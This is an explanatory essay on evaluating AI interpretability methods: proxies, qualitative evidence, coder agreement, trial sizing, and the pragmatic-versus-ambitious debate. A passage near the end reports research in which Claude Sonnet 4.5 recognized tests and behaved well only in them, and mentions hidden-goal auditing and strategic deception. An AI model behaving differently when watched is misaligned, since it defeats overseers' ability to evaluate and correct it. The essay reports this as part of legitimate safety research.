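One of their examples is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can make better predictions by subtracting the normal pressure for the patient's age from the reading. A reading of 150 is 30 above normal for someone whose normal pressure is 120, but only 10 above if their normal pressure is 140. Age improves the predictions even though age alone carries no information about the disease. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

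Many popular explanation methods mark suppressor variables as important. A doctor who sees age near the top of the list may conclude that the disease is linked to age, or that the model is wrong. A hiring model may use an applicant's sex to remove the influence of sex from another input, and a regulator may take the explanation as a sign of discrimination. A deletion test will not reveal these misunderstandings, because the model does perform worse without the variable.

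Haufe and colleagues propose a formal requirement that a method mark an input as important only if that input is statistically associated with what the model is meant to predict. Researchers can then prove whether a method meets the requirement, or test it on artificial data. More generally, Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, then define the problem formally, and only then design a method.

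This is a strong case against scoring explanations before stating what question they answer. It is compatible with Lipton's argument, because defining one narrow question is much less than giving a complete formula for everything people want.

No single definition will suit everyone. The developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know that the model uses age, but a method that met the association requirement would omit age. The regulator wants to know whether sex "unduly" affects hiring, and someone has to decide what counts as undue before a mathematician can formalize it. Haufe and colleagues accept that a formal definition cannot readily be validated by formal means, and recommend seeking consensus among people from different professions.

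### Whether interpretability is the right target

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that researchers should try to define or measure interpretability at all. In *Against Interpretability* (2019), she argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination. In her view, researchers who treat interpretability as the problem overlook other ways to reach the same end, so she recommends discussing the ends directly where possible.

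In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a similar view of medicine. He argues that a model's opacity matters if it interferes with ensuring that the model works beyond its original setting or with helping clinicians make good decisions with it. He examines alternatives to explainable AI, including reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in relying on a process because it is reliable, even if they cannot say how it works.

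If Krishnan is right, the difficulty of measuring interpretability matters less than it seems, because people can often directly measure the goals it serves. A hospital can count wrong diagnoses, and a lender can compare error rates between groups. This works well when an explanation is only a means to such goals, although some of them, such as fairness, raise the same arguments about value. It works less well when people are entitled to the explanation itself. An applicant who wants to challenge a lender's refusal under European law needs to know which facts it used, and she cannot learn that from evidence that the model is usually right.

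### Which obstacles better methods could remove

Better methods could remove most of the obstacles that come from cost or missing data. Cheaper experiments would let researchers test explanations on more kinds of people and tasks. Researchers could also check more claims about faithfulness by using models whose contents are known. Developers of scores can close loopholes as people find them, but they will have to keep doing so as long as anyone benefits from a high score. Some researchers say the field is too young for settled metrics, and they may be right about these obstacles.

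Better measurement cannot settle how much correctness to give up for a more compact explanation, or whether a lender may use postcodes. People have to decide these questions by agreement, by law or by considering what an explanation is for. Once they have chosen a standard, researchers can measure how well an explanation meets it.

Incomplete objectives belong partly to each group. Privacy researchers formalized a vague aim, and others may do the same for aims nobody can yet write down. But people cannot write a test for a harm they have not thought of, so they will still have reason to examine a model that passes every test they have.

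## What makes qualitative evidence rigorous

Even after a model has passed every test, people can gather qualitative evidence about it by reading its rules, looking at what its neurons respond to, or talking to its users. Such evidence has a poor reputation in machine learning, partly because many researchers have offered only a few convincing examples. But qualitative evidence can be more than anecdotal, as when scientists discovered cells by looking at them.

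### Why numbers can come too early

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Anthropic researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that interpretability is a young science, so its researchers should expect to rely on qualitative results more than those in mature sciences do. They point out that biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells. They accept measurement but want researchers to keep returning to qualitative results to check that the numbers mean what they seem to mean.

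One reason is that a summary statistic leaves out most of the data. Olah and Jermyn use a well-known example, Anscombe's quartet, which consists of four small datasets with 11 points each. In all four, the average *x* is 9, the average *y* is about 7.5, and the correlation is about 0.82. Plots of the data look completely different:

- The first shows points scattered loosely around a rising line.
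- The second shows a smooth curve.
- The third shows a straight line with one point far above it.
- The fourth shows a vertical column of points and a single distant point, which produces the whole correlation.

Statistics work better when scientists already know which explanations they are comparing. Physicists can test general relativity against a rival theory by measuring a quantity that would differ between the two. A physicist in the 1800s comparing explanations of the sun's energy would have missed the right one however carefully he measured, because nobody knew about nuclear reactions. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, since they still disagree about whether "features" are the right thing to look for in a network.

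Olah and Jermyn criticize papers that define a metric, claim that it corresponds to some property, and then measure it rigorously. They compare this to "cargo-cult science", Richard Feynman's term for work that copies the outward form of science. Error bars show how precisely researchers have measured the metric, but not whether it tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn suggest that researchers rely on such metrics because a standard line plot needs only a single number and is easy to defend, while showing thousands of features requires purpose-built visual tools.

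These are good reasons to look at the data before trusting a score, but they don't show that looking is reliable. Olah and Jermyn admit that people can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research.

### A penalty that scored well

Olah and Jermyn's own example comes from sparse autoencoders. The usual L1 penalty on the *z* values (the strengths of the features) keeps most features inactive, but it also shrinks the values of features that should be strongly active. This makes the autoencoder's approximation of the network worse.

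In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues describe an attempt to fix this with a different penalty:

penalty = (*A*/*B*) × tanh(*B* × *z*)

*A* and *B* are settings, and tanh is a function that roughly equals its input when the input is small but levels off at 1. If *A* and *B* are both 1, a *z* of 0.1 adds about 0.1 to either penalty. Raising *z* from 3 to 6 adds 3 to the L1 penalty but only about 0.005 to the tanh penalty, so the tanh penalty does almost nothing to shrink strong features.

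The researchers judged the result by L0, the average number of features active at once, and loss recovered, which is how much of the network's performance survives when the approximation replaces the real activations. The tanh autoencoders offered a better combination of the two, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active very often, in some cases more than 10% of the time.

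L0, the average number of features active per token, could not have shown this. Suppose one autoencoder has 1,000 features, each active on 1% of tokens, so its L0 is 10. Another has 50 features active on 10% of tokens and 950 active on about 0.53%. Its L0 is also 10, but half of that comes from the 50 frequent features, which are unlikely to stand for anything specific because they are active on one token in ten.

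The team failed to fix the problem and set the penalty aside. By the August issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the problem had disappeared. The researchers guessed that other changes to training had fixed it, but had not run the experiments to find out which. The January issue of *Circuits Updates* (2025) listed a tanh penalty as part of the team's training method.

The team was therefore right, from inspection, that those autoencoders were worse than their scores suggested. But inspection could not show why, and the team wrongly concluded that the approach was no longer promising. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so they are evidence of what happened to one team, not of how often scores are misleading.

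### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn propose a test for separating real findings from illusions, the "signal of structure". A qualitative observation passes if it contains a pattern that could only have come from the object being studied, and not from noise, an artefact of the instrument or any other source, even if nobody understands what the pattern reflects. For example, the cells that Robert Hooke drew in the 17th century were too regular to be noise and too intricate to be a flaw in his microscope.

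Olah and Jermyn apply the test to InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. Researchers have visualized the weights connecting these curve detectors, which tend to be positive between detectors for similar angles and negative between detectors for opposing ones. This pattern can't come from the input image, because the weights stay the same whatever image the network receives.

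Olah and Jermyn claim that such patterns remain convincing even if the researcher picked the best example out of many. This is true if the pattern correctly predicts enough weights. Suppose a rule about angles correctly predicts whether each of 30 weights is positive or negative. If the signs were independent and random, the chance of this would be 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A researcher who searched a million groups of neurons would have about a 0.1% chance of finding such a match by luck. If the rule covered only ten weights, the same search would turn up nearly a thousand matches by luck.

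Researchers can seldom do this calculation for a real pattern, because they usually notice the rule after seeing the weights. They have to judge instead whether the pattern is far too complex to have arisen by chance, which is easy for Hooke's cells and much harder for a slight tendency in a few weights.

Some saliency maps fail the test because most of their striking detail comes from the photograph. If a map shows the outline of a dog, the network may have relied on the outline, or the method may have copied the edges in the picture, as some methods do even when the network's parameters are random. Olah and Jermyn say that the maps' detail is therefore no evidence about the network, and that researchers need some other argument or experiment. They don't conclude that the maps are worthless.

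Researchers can use a randomized network to check whether a finding has other sources. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

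The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after randomizing its parameters. Although the model had learned nothing, some of its activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The usual statistical correction would remove these weak correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is much stronger than chance and no stronger than a random network would give. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the model. For example, keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing everything else shows whether the pattern was already in the embeddings.

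A pattern that passes may still have several incompatible explanations. Olah and Jermyn accept that people could argue about how to interpret the curve-detector weights. The signal of structure is good evidence that there is something to explain, but researchers need further evidence to choose between explanations.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive claims

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos warned in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) that the field relied too heavily on intuition. They discussed saliency maps and studies of single neurons, where a picture or a neuron that seems to make sense can persuade researchers without any test of whether the network uses it. They accepted intuition as a starting point but wanted researchers to turn it into a hypothesis that an experiment could prove wrong.

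Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, build on this argument and set three standards:

- A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong.
- A claim is reproducible if the same method keeps finding the same mechanism, including on somewhat different data.
- A claim is predictive if it specifies what should happen under new conditions.

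Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose one neuron controls the choice, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is biased, or it might detect men, in which case it may not be. Both readings fit every training example, so repeating the analysis on similar data can't distinguish them. Testing a sentence about a man who is not a doctor can help, because the two readings predict different responses from the neuron.

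A qualitative finding can meet all three standards. For example, suppose a researcher claims that a neuron responds to curves bending to the left. Someone could prove the claim wrong by drawing a left-bending curve that leaves the neuron inactive. Other researchers can show the same pictures to the same network and look for similar neurons in other networks. They can also use the claim to predict how the neuron will respond to new pictures. These tests don't require a score for how curved a picture is, although someone who tests 100 pictures will probably report how many matched the prediction.

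A vague description of a feature is hard to test. If a researcher says that a feature is "related to authority", they can interpret almost any passage that activates it as fitting the description. They can avoid this by writing down, before checking the activations, which new passages should activate the feature and which should not.

Olah and Jermyn would let a striking pattern count as evidence before anyone has a hypothesis, while Leavitt and Morcos want a falsifiable claim. These positions conflict less if we separate whether a pattern exists from what it means. A pattern as clear as the cells Hooke saw can establish that something is there, and researchers can test even that by checking whether the pattern also appears in a randomized copy of the network. Leavitt and Morcos's demand seems right for claims about what the pattern means.

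Numbers don't guarantee that a method will meet these standards either. Lee and colleagues graded four families of methods and found that none met all three. Sparse autoencoders, one of the four, come with many scores but failed on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the data used to find them. In one case, researchers using chat data found a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to text from the web.

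### Observations that became tests

In their 2025 study of random networks, Heap and colleagues moved from a qualitative observation to a quantitative test. They had noticed that many autoencoder features respond to only one or a few tokens, which led them to measure entropy. Entropy separated trained from random networks when the usual scores did not.

Entropy alone would have misled Heap and colleagues. It was also high in the control, where each token entered the network as fresh noise, because features there had no consistent tokens to respond to. High entropy can therefore mean that a feature is abstract or meaningless, and researchers need the descriptions to tell which. Heap and colleagues also published a random sample of features with the passages that activated them, which lets readers judge the features more fairly than a few hand-picked examples would.

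In another test inspired by this control, *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how much each feature entering part of a network affects each feature leaving it. Far fewer of these effects were substantial in trained networks than in random ones. This suggests that the method detects something the network has learned, though it doesn't show what any particular connection means.

Anthropic's team had turned a different observation into a test in 2024. A feature that seemed to represent flowers, the researchers wrote, might be active for a description of one kind of flower but not another. To find out how serious this problem was, they had a language model write pairs of sentences that differed in a single concept, such as photosynthesis or sarcasm. For features active on only one sentence of a pair, they gave the model Claude examples of what activated the feature and asked it to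 pick the sentence that did so. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers call interpretability "a nebulous concept" and say the test measures only one notion of it.

### Interviews and thinking aloud

Researchers can't learn about the people who use a model by looking at features. To find out why a loan officer ignores explanations, a researcher might interview her. The Incidental Economist's *What Does “Good” Qualitative Research Look Like?* explains that interviews are flexible enough to produce knowledge the researcher didn't anticipate. A questionnaire can only cover reasons somebody has already thought of. According to the guide, researchers should also justify their design and explain what theory guided their questions.

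Interpreting an interview involves several kinds of inference, which *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026) sets out. Suppose the officer says, "I just look at the score." A researcher could make any of these claims:

1. She says that she looks only at the score.
2. Her remark belongs in a category with other remarks about saving time.
3. She doesn't expect an explanation to change her decision.
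4. She shows automation bias, a tendency to trust machines too readily.

Each claim goes further beyond her words than the one before, so each needs more support. Researchers look for that support by comparing evidence from different people, times and records. If the lender's computer logs show that she opened the explanation in only 3 of 50 cases, they give some support to the third claim but don't establish the fourth, since she may have learned from experience that the explanations add nothing. To claim that the whole office works this way, a researcher also has to show how the individual accounts fit together and look for officers whose accounts don't fit.

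People often can't remember or explain how they made a decision. In a think-aloud session, they say what they are thinking as they work, so the researcher can hear when someone misreads an explanation. But talking can make people think harder than usual, as it seems to have done in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with plates of food. A researcher can instead record people working silently and ask them to comment on the recording afterwards. This doesn't affect the original decisions, but people may invent reasons they didn't have at the time.

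### How far coders agree

Interviews and think-aloud sessions produce many pages of text, which researchers organize by coding, or attaching labels such as "saves time" or "doubts the model" to passages. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of how interpretability research has influenced work on language processing, two researchers coded 70 survey responses and the titles and abstracts of 556 papers. They coded the survey responses independently, compared their codes and resolved disagreements, then coded a second time. They also published the changes they made when merging similar codes, so others can check them.

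The share of passages on which two coders agree is a poor measure of reliability, because they would agree on some by chance. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people code 100 passages for whether the speaker doubts the model.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
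|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 40 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 passages. Each said "yes" half the time, so if they had answered independently, they would both have said "yes" to 25% of passages and "no" to another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and

kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" on a widely used scale, though the statisticians who proposed it admitted that the divisions were arbitrary.

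The same 80% agreement can be no better than chance. Suppose each coder says "yes" to 90 of 100 passages, and they agree on 80, all of them "yes". Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is about −0.11. Researchers should therefore report the full table as well as kappa, and calculate both from the independent round, since coders who have discussed their differences will agree more.

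A low kappa often means that the codes need clearer definitions. It can also mean that a passage has two reasonable readings, and some qualitative researchers would rather report both than train coders to choose the same one. In a 2026 webinar that Haux recounts in *Quality in Qualitative Research*, Karen O'Reilly observed that qualitative researchers are easily drawn into defending their work by the standards of other methods. Her point matters most when the aim is to understand one person's experience. But if researchers report that 30% of users doubted the model, readers need to know whether another coder would have counted the same passages.

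Some researchers now have a language model do the coding. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pilot study in which a language model used a written codebook to compare the claims in interpretability papers with the evidence for them. The model placed each claim and its evidence on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which rises from associations through interventions to counterfactuals. If a paper showed only that a network's activations correlate with a concept, but claimed that the network uses the concept, the claim would be one rung above the evidence. Readers can inspect the rules in a written codebook, but people still need to code a sample themselves to check whether the language model applies those rules as intended.

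### Grading qualities as present, partial or absent

Researchers can also grade a quality directly. In *xMICD*, Vatiwutipong, Keeratisiwakul and colleagues (2026) did this for ways of representing medical diagnoses. Hospitals record diagnoses with standard codes. One common version has about 70,000 codes, so researchers usually condense a patient's codes before training a model on them. One method records whether the patient has any diagnosis in each of a set of clinical groups, such as kidney failure. Another, ICD2Vec, converts the codes into 1,024 numbers that have no individual meaning. The new method, xMICD, uses ICD2Vec to calculate how closely a patient's diagnoses resemble each clinical group.

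Most versions of xMICD predicted outcomes about as well as ICD2Vec. To compare interpretability, Vatiwutipong and colleagues wrote that no quantitative metric was widely accepted, and graded five properties as present, partially present or absent:

- Readable features have names that a clinician would recognize.
- Understandable features refer to real things that users can reason about.
- Meaningful features match plausible clinical concepts.
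- Trackable features can be traced to the original data.
- Simulatable features come from a calculation that a person could reconstruct.

The simple groups did well on all five properties. ICD2Vec was only partly trackable and lacked the other four. xMICD kept most of the groups' readability, but it was only partly trackable and fell between the other two methods on simulatability.

The grades are already measurements by Stevens's definition, even if they are called qualitative, because they follow an order and so form an ordinal scale. They may not be good measurements, however. Vatiwutipong and colleagues give reasons for their grades, but they graded their own method and describe no independent raters. They could test the scale by having several clinicians grade the three representations using the same definitions, without telling them which was new, and calculating kappa to measure their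 agreement. Weighted kappa would suit ordered grades because it treats "present" against "partial" as a smaller disagreement than "present" against "absent".

The reasons behind the grades are more useful to a doctor than the grades. xMICD can give a patient a value above zero for kidney failure without any diagnosis of kidney disease, because the patient's other diagnoses resemble it. Vatiwutipong and colleagues warn that a clinician could take such a value too literally. A doctor who saw only a grade for "meaningful" would not know to watch for that mistake.

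## How a researcher chooses an evaluation

Grades like these may be enough for a researcher comparing ways to represent diagnoses, but a hospital that plans to show one of those representations to its doctors needs to know whether it will help them. The right evaluation therefore depends on the claim and on who will act on the result.

### Advice from the two papers

Doshi-Velez and Kim end their paper with recommendations for researchers, the main one being that the type of evaluation should match the claim, since readers would object to a paper about reliability that reported only accuracy. Researchers who claim to help with a particular application should test their method in that application, or on people doing a closely related task. Those who claim only a better way of optimizing a class of models, such as sparse linear models, can use a formal proxy.

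Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask researchers to report how the problem is incomplete, at what level they evaluate, and which factors in the task and the method are relevant.

For example, researchers working on a healthcare system might report that it lacks some information about patients, that each explanation covers one decision, and that they tested the explanations in a real application. Researchers working on sparse linear models might report a similar gap, but explanations of a model's general patterns. Readers could then see that a good result for the linear models is little evidence that the healthcare system's explanations work.

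Lipton wants researchers to begin by choosing a specific definition of interpretability. Those who mean decomposability, for instance, could list every input and parameter with its meaning in plain words. He also asks for direct evidence of transparency and a stated objective for any post-hoc explanation.

These recommendations work well together, because a researcher must define the terms of a claim before matching an evaluation to it. Neither paper discusses how much evidence is enough, which depends on what people will do with the result.

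### Six questions to answer first

A researcher can turn this advice into six questions. The order matters because each answer narrows the choices that follow.

1. What exactly is the claim?
2. Who is the explanation for?
3. What decision will the result inform?
4. Has anyone validated a proxy for this use?
5. What would a wrong score cost?
6. What evidence would refute the claim?

Researchers often claim more than their evidence supports, even when they have intervened on a network instead of only measuring correlations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. If researchers change the activations in one layer and the model refuses more often, they can claim that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the intervention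 will work against new ways of tricking the model.

The intended user affects what counts as a good result. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they already know over a smaller, more opaque one, while a hospital ethicist might care only whether the decisions are ethical.

The decision an evaluation will inform determines what the researcher has to compare. A laboratory choosing which of five methods to develop needs only a ranking. A hospital deciding whether to show explanations needs to know how much they improve on showing the prediction alone. If the hospital would make the same choice whatever the result, it can skip the study.

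A proxy validated for one use may not suit another. People take longer to work through models with more operations, so the number of operations is a reasonable proxy for how long someone will need, but not for whether they will notice the model's mistakes.

The consequences of a wrong score determine how much checking is worthwhile. Researchers who study neural networks from the inside often look for a circuit, the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares about 7,500 defensible analyses of one model's behaviour on one task. Two analyses chosen at random led to different claims about the circuit 73% of the time. The most common claim was that the circuit is in the network's early layers (41% of analyses), followed by the late layers (28%). A researcher who uses one such analysis to plan the next experiment may lose a few weeks, but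 an organization that uses it to explain a decision to the person affected may give that person a false account.

Researchers should decide what would refute a claim before they see the results. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes three ways to refute one. Mathematical analysis can refute a claim about a formal property, a controlled benchmark can refute a claim that a type of model cannot do a task, and a user study can refute a claim about what people can predict. For claims about causes inside a model, Lee and colleagues require a stable component to test, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for success or failure.

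The following table applies these questions to some common claims.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted risk never falls when blood pressure rises | Mathematical proof | One counterexample |
| A method finds smaller models of a type people already understand | Size and accuracy on standard datasets, plus the earlier user study | A rival method finds smaller models that are just as accurate |
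| An explanation names the inputs the model relied on | Changes to the inputs, and tests on models whose contents are known | Changing all the named inputs together leaves the output the same |
| People can predict the model with the explanation's help | Forward simulation by the intended users, with and without it | They predict no better with it |
| The explanation improves decisions | A trial with the intended users on the real task | They decide no better than with the prediction alone |
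| Users ignore explanations because they lack time | Interviews, observation and computer logs | They still ignore explanations when they have time |

The lack of a statistically significant difference in a user study is not enough to conclude "no better", because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

### A hospital chooses an explanation

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. Doctors use the prediction to decide who gets a home visit from a nurse. The hospital's team is considering five types of explanation, including a list of the most influential inputs and a display of similar past patients.

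The team claims that an explanation will help doctors anticipate what the model does, and so notice when a prediction doesn't suit the patient. The users are ward doctors with about two minutes per patient. The hospital will use the result to decide which explanation to display, if any. Nobody has validated a proxy for this use. A wrong choice could cause some patients to miss a visit they need, though the hospital can change the display later. The team will reject the claim if doctors do no better with explanations than with predictions alone.

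The team shouldn't choose an explanation just because doctors trust it most. Lipton warns that the short-term goal of building doctors' trust through transparent models might clash with the longer-term goal of improving health care. Trust ratings could still help predict whether doctors will use the display.

The team starts with interviews, because the answers may change what it needs to measure. Suppose eight doctors describe recent cases in which they disagreed with the model's output, and several mention that the patient lived alone, which the hospital's records don't show. The team learns that the display should list the model's inputs, and that the trial should include patients about whom the doctor knows something those inputs leave out. Eight interviews can't show how common such cases are or which explanation works best.

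The team then uses proxies, which require little more than computer time. It trains a version of the model to rely almost entirely on the number of previous admissions and checks whether each type of explanation reflects this. It also enters the same patient twice to see whether the explanation stays the same. If three of the five types fail, doctors don't need to test them, but these checks can't show that either of the remaining two will help.

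The trial comes last because doctors' time is the most expensive part. Doctors predict the model's output for a series of patients, some with an explanation and some without. If an explanation doesn't improve their predictions, the team can interview a few of the doctors again to find out whether they misread it, ignored it or already knew the information in it.

### How many doctors the trial needs

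Suppose doctors correctly predict the model's output 70% of the time without an explanation, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. A standard approximation for the number of answers needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

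where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Here

*n* = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290

Twelve doctors judging 24 patients each would give 288 answers, which looks like enough for one group. But the formula assumes independent answers, and two answers from the same doctor tend to be alike because some doctors understand the model better than others. If the correlation between answers from the same doctor is 0.1, the team should divide the number of answers by

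1 + (24 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.3

The 288 answers therefore provide only about as much information as 87 independent ones. With two groups of that size, the chance of detecting the rise is about one in three. Even if the team observed a rise of 10 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way, so the explanation might have helped a great deal or done slight harm.

Giving each doctor more patients won't solve the problem, because with a correlation of 0.1, answers from 12 doctors can never give more information than 120 independent answers. The team would need about 40 doctors in each group, each judging 24 patients. Comparing both explanations with no explanation would take three groups, or about 120 doctors, which few hospitals could spare.

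A study needs fewer doctors if each one works both with and without explanations, because differences between doctors then largely cancel out. If 12 doctors each judge 24 patients with explanations and 24 without, the 288 answers per condition are worth about 320 independent ones (288 ÷ 0.9), provided that the explanations help every doctor about equally. But doctors who start with explanations may remember what they learned and do better without them too, which would hide part of the benefit. The team can randomize which condition comes first and check whether the order makes a difference.

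The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The original 288 answers would be equivalent to about 197 independent answers if the correlation were 0.02, and about 51 if it were 0.2. A pilot study can give a rough estimate of the correlation. The doctors should also see different patients, because answers about the same patient tend to be alike as well.

Correct predictions would support only half of the team's claim. In the apartment experiments, people who could simulate a model well were not necessarily good at correcting it, so the team should hold a separate session in which doctors decide who gets a home visit. If the model is wrong about a quarter of patients, only six of each doctor's 24 decisions test whether the doctor notices a mistake. The team could include more patients the model gets wrong, but doctors might then become more suspicious of the model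 than they would be at work.

The team also needs to know which decisions were right. It could check them against records of past patients, but a patient who stayed well after a home visit may have needed that visit. The asthma patients in the pneumonia data similarly survived because of their treatment. Records of patients who had no visit are a better test, although doctors may have judged those patients to be at lower risk.

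### The dispute over proxy tasks

The hospital's explanations have a known purpose. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a neural network's internal workings relate to its behaviour, disagree about whether each project needs one. Barez and colleagues describe six approaches to this research. Two of them, which they call pragmatic and ambitious, have been the subject of open debate since December 2025.

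That month, Neel Nanda and colleagues made the pragmatic case in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Unlike the formal proxies that Doshi-Velez and Kim discuss, such a task may be quite close to the real problem.

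One of their examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well in them. Its activations contained a pattern associated with being tested, and when researchers subtracted that pattern, the rate rose to about 8%. The goal was to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and the proxy task was to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

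If the pattern also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour that the researchers found. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say it is important to check.

They also report that they spent much of their time in 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and approximation error in sparse autoencoders, and they now think proxy tasks would have taught them more. Nobody knew how low the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, but when they tried proxy tasks, the classifiers mostly did not. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. The team decided to give this research lower priority, and doubts that it could have made that decision with any confidence from approximation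 error.

Nanda and colleagues suggest testing a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress towards the real goal. They acknowledge the danger of Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked others to find it. The investigators had access to a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could rely largely on a good search tool. It is unclear whether the same methods would find a goal that nobody had planted.

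Leo Gao of OpenAI replied four days later, in a personal capacity, with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. He compares this to using a debugger, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once, whereas printing a few values at a time gives a patchy and sometimes misleading picture of a fault. He also expects future AI to be very different from current models, and thinks researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

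Gao proposes quantitative tests of explanations. One replaces a network's activations with activations simulated from the explanations, then checks whether the network still performs as well. Another removes everything outside a circuit to see whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone. He says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest such metrics, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. As a sign of progress, he compares a 2022 circuit containing more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with recent circuits for roughly similar behaviours that need only about half a dozen much smaller parts. The recent circuits come from models trained to be easier to interpret, which makes the comparison less direct.

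These scores are also proxies and can be wrong. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits found by four standard methods in language models. Between 13.2% and 24.4% of the time, the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well got the better score on a common measure of faithfulness. They attribute this to the test, which replaces the signals from outside a circuit and so changes the conditions in which the circuit operates.

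A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible, since no person could keep all the detail of a large network in mind. A researcher who wanted to answer even one question with certainty would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The commenter still wants some researchers to continue this work, partly because its methods may transfer better to very different AI systems.

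A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post objects to planning research around its expected impact, arguing that this steers people away from important discoveries and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which understanding led to practical improvements. For example, the discovery of induction heads, components that help a language model continue a repeated pattern, contributed to better designs for another type of model. Such cases show that open-ended research can have practical benefits, but a list of successes can't show how often it does.

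*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a stronger claim, that researchers who pursue both understanding and a metric will end up pursuing only the metric. The experience of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, suggests otherwise. According to Nanda and colleagues, the team explores freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Sonnet work began because the team was curious what would happen if they made the model more inclined to think it was in real use. Trying to maximize the misbehaviour they found would have ruined the test, because they needed to measure it accurately.

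In practice the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Nanda and colleagues want some of the field to do curiosity-driven research, but they recommend limiting it to short periods, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that can validate the findings. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of a particular intervention, and Gao's tests of circuits involve such predictions. The two sides still disagree about what counts as success. Gao accepts better scores for features and circuits as progress in themselves, while Nanda and colleagues want evidence, such as a change in the model's behavior, that doesn't depend only on interpretability concepts.

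Neither side reports how many projects of each type failed, so the debate offers little evidence about which approach is more productive overall. For a single project, it is better to choose based on how the result will be used. A team that must soon decide whether a model is safe to release needs a task that closely resembles that decision. If a team doesn't yet know which parts of a network are worth measuring, it has good reason to explore first, since a task chosen too early may test the wrong thing.
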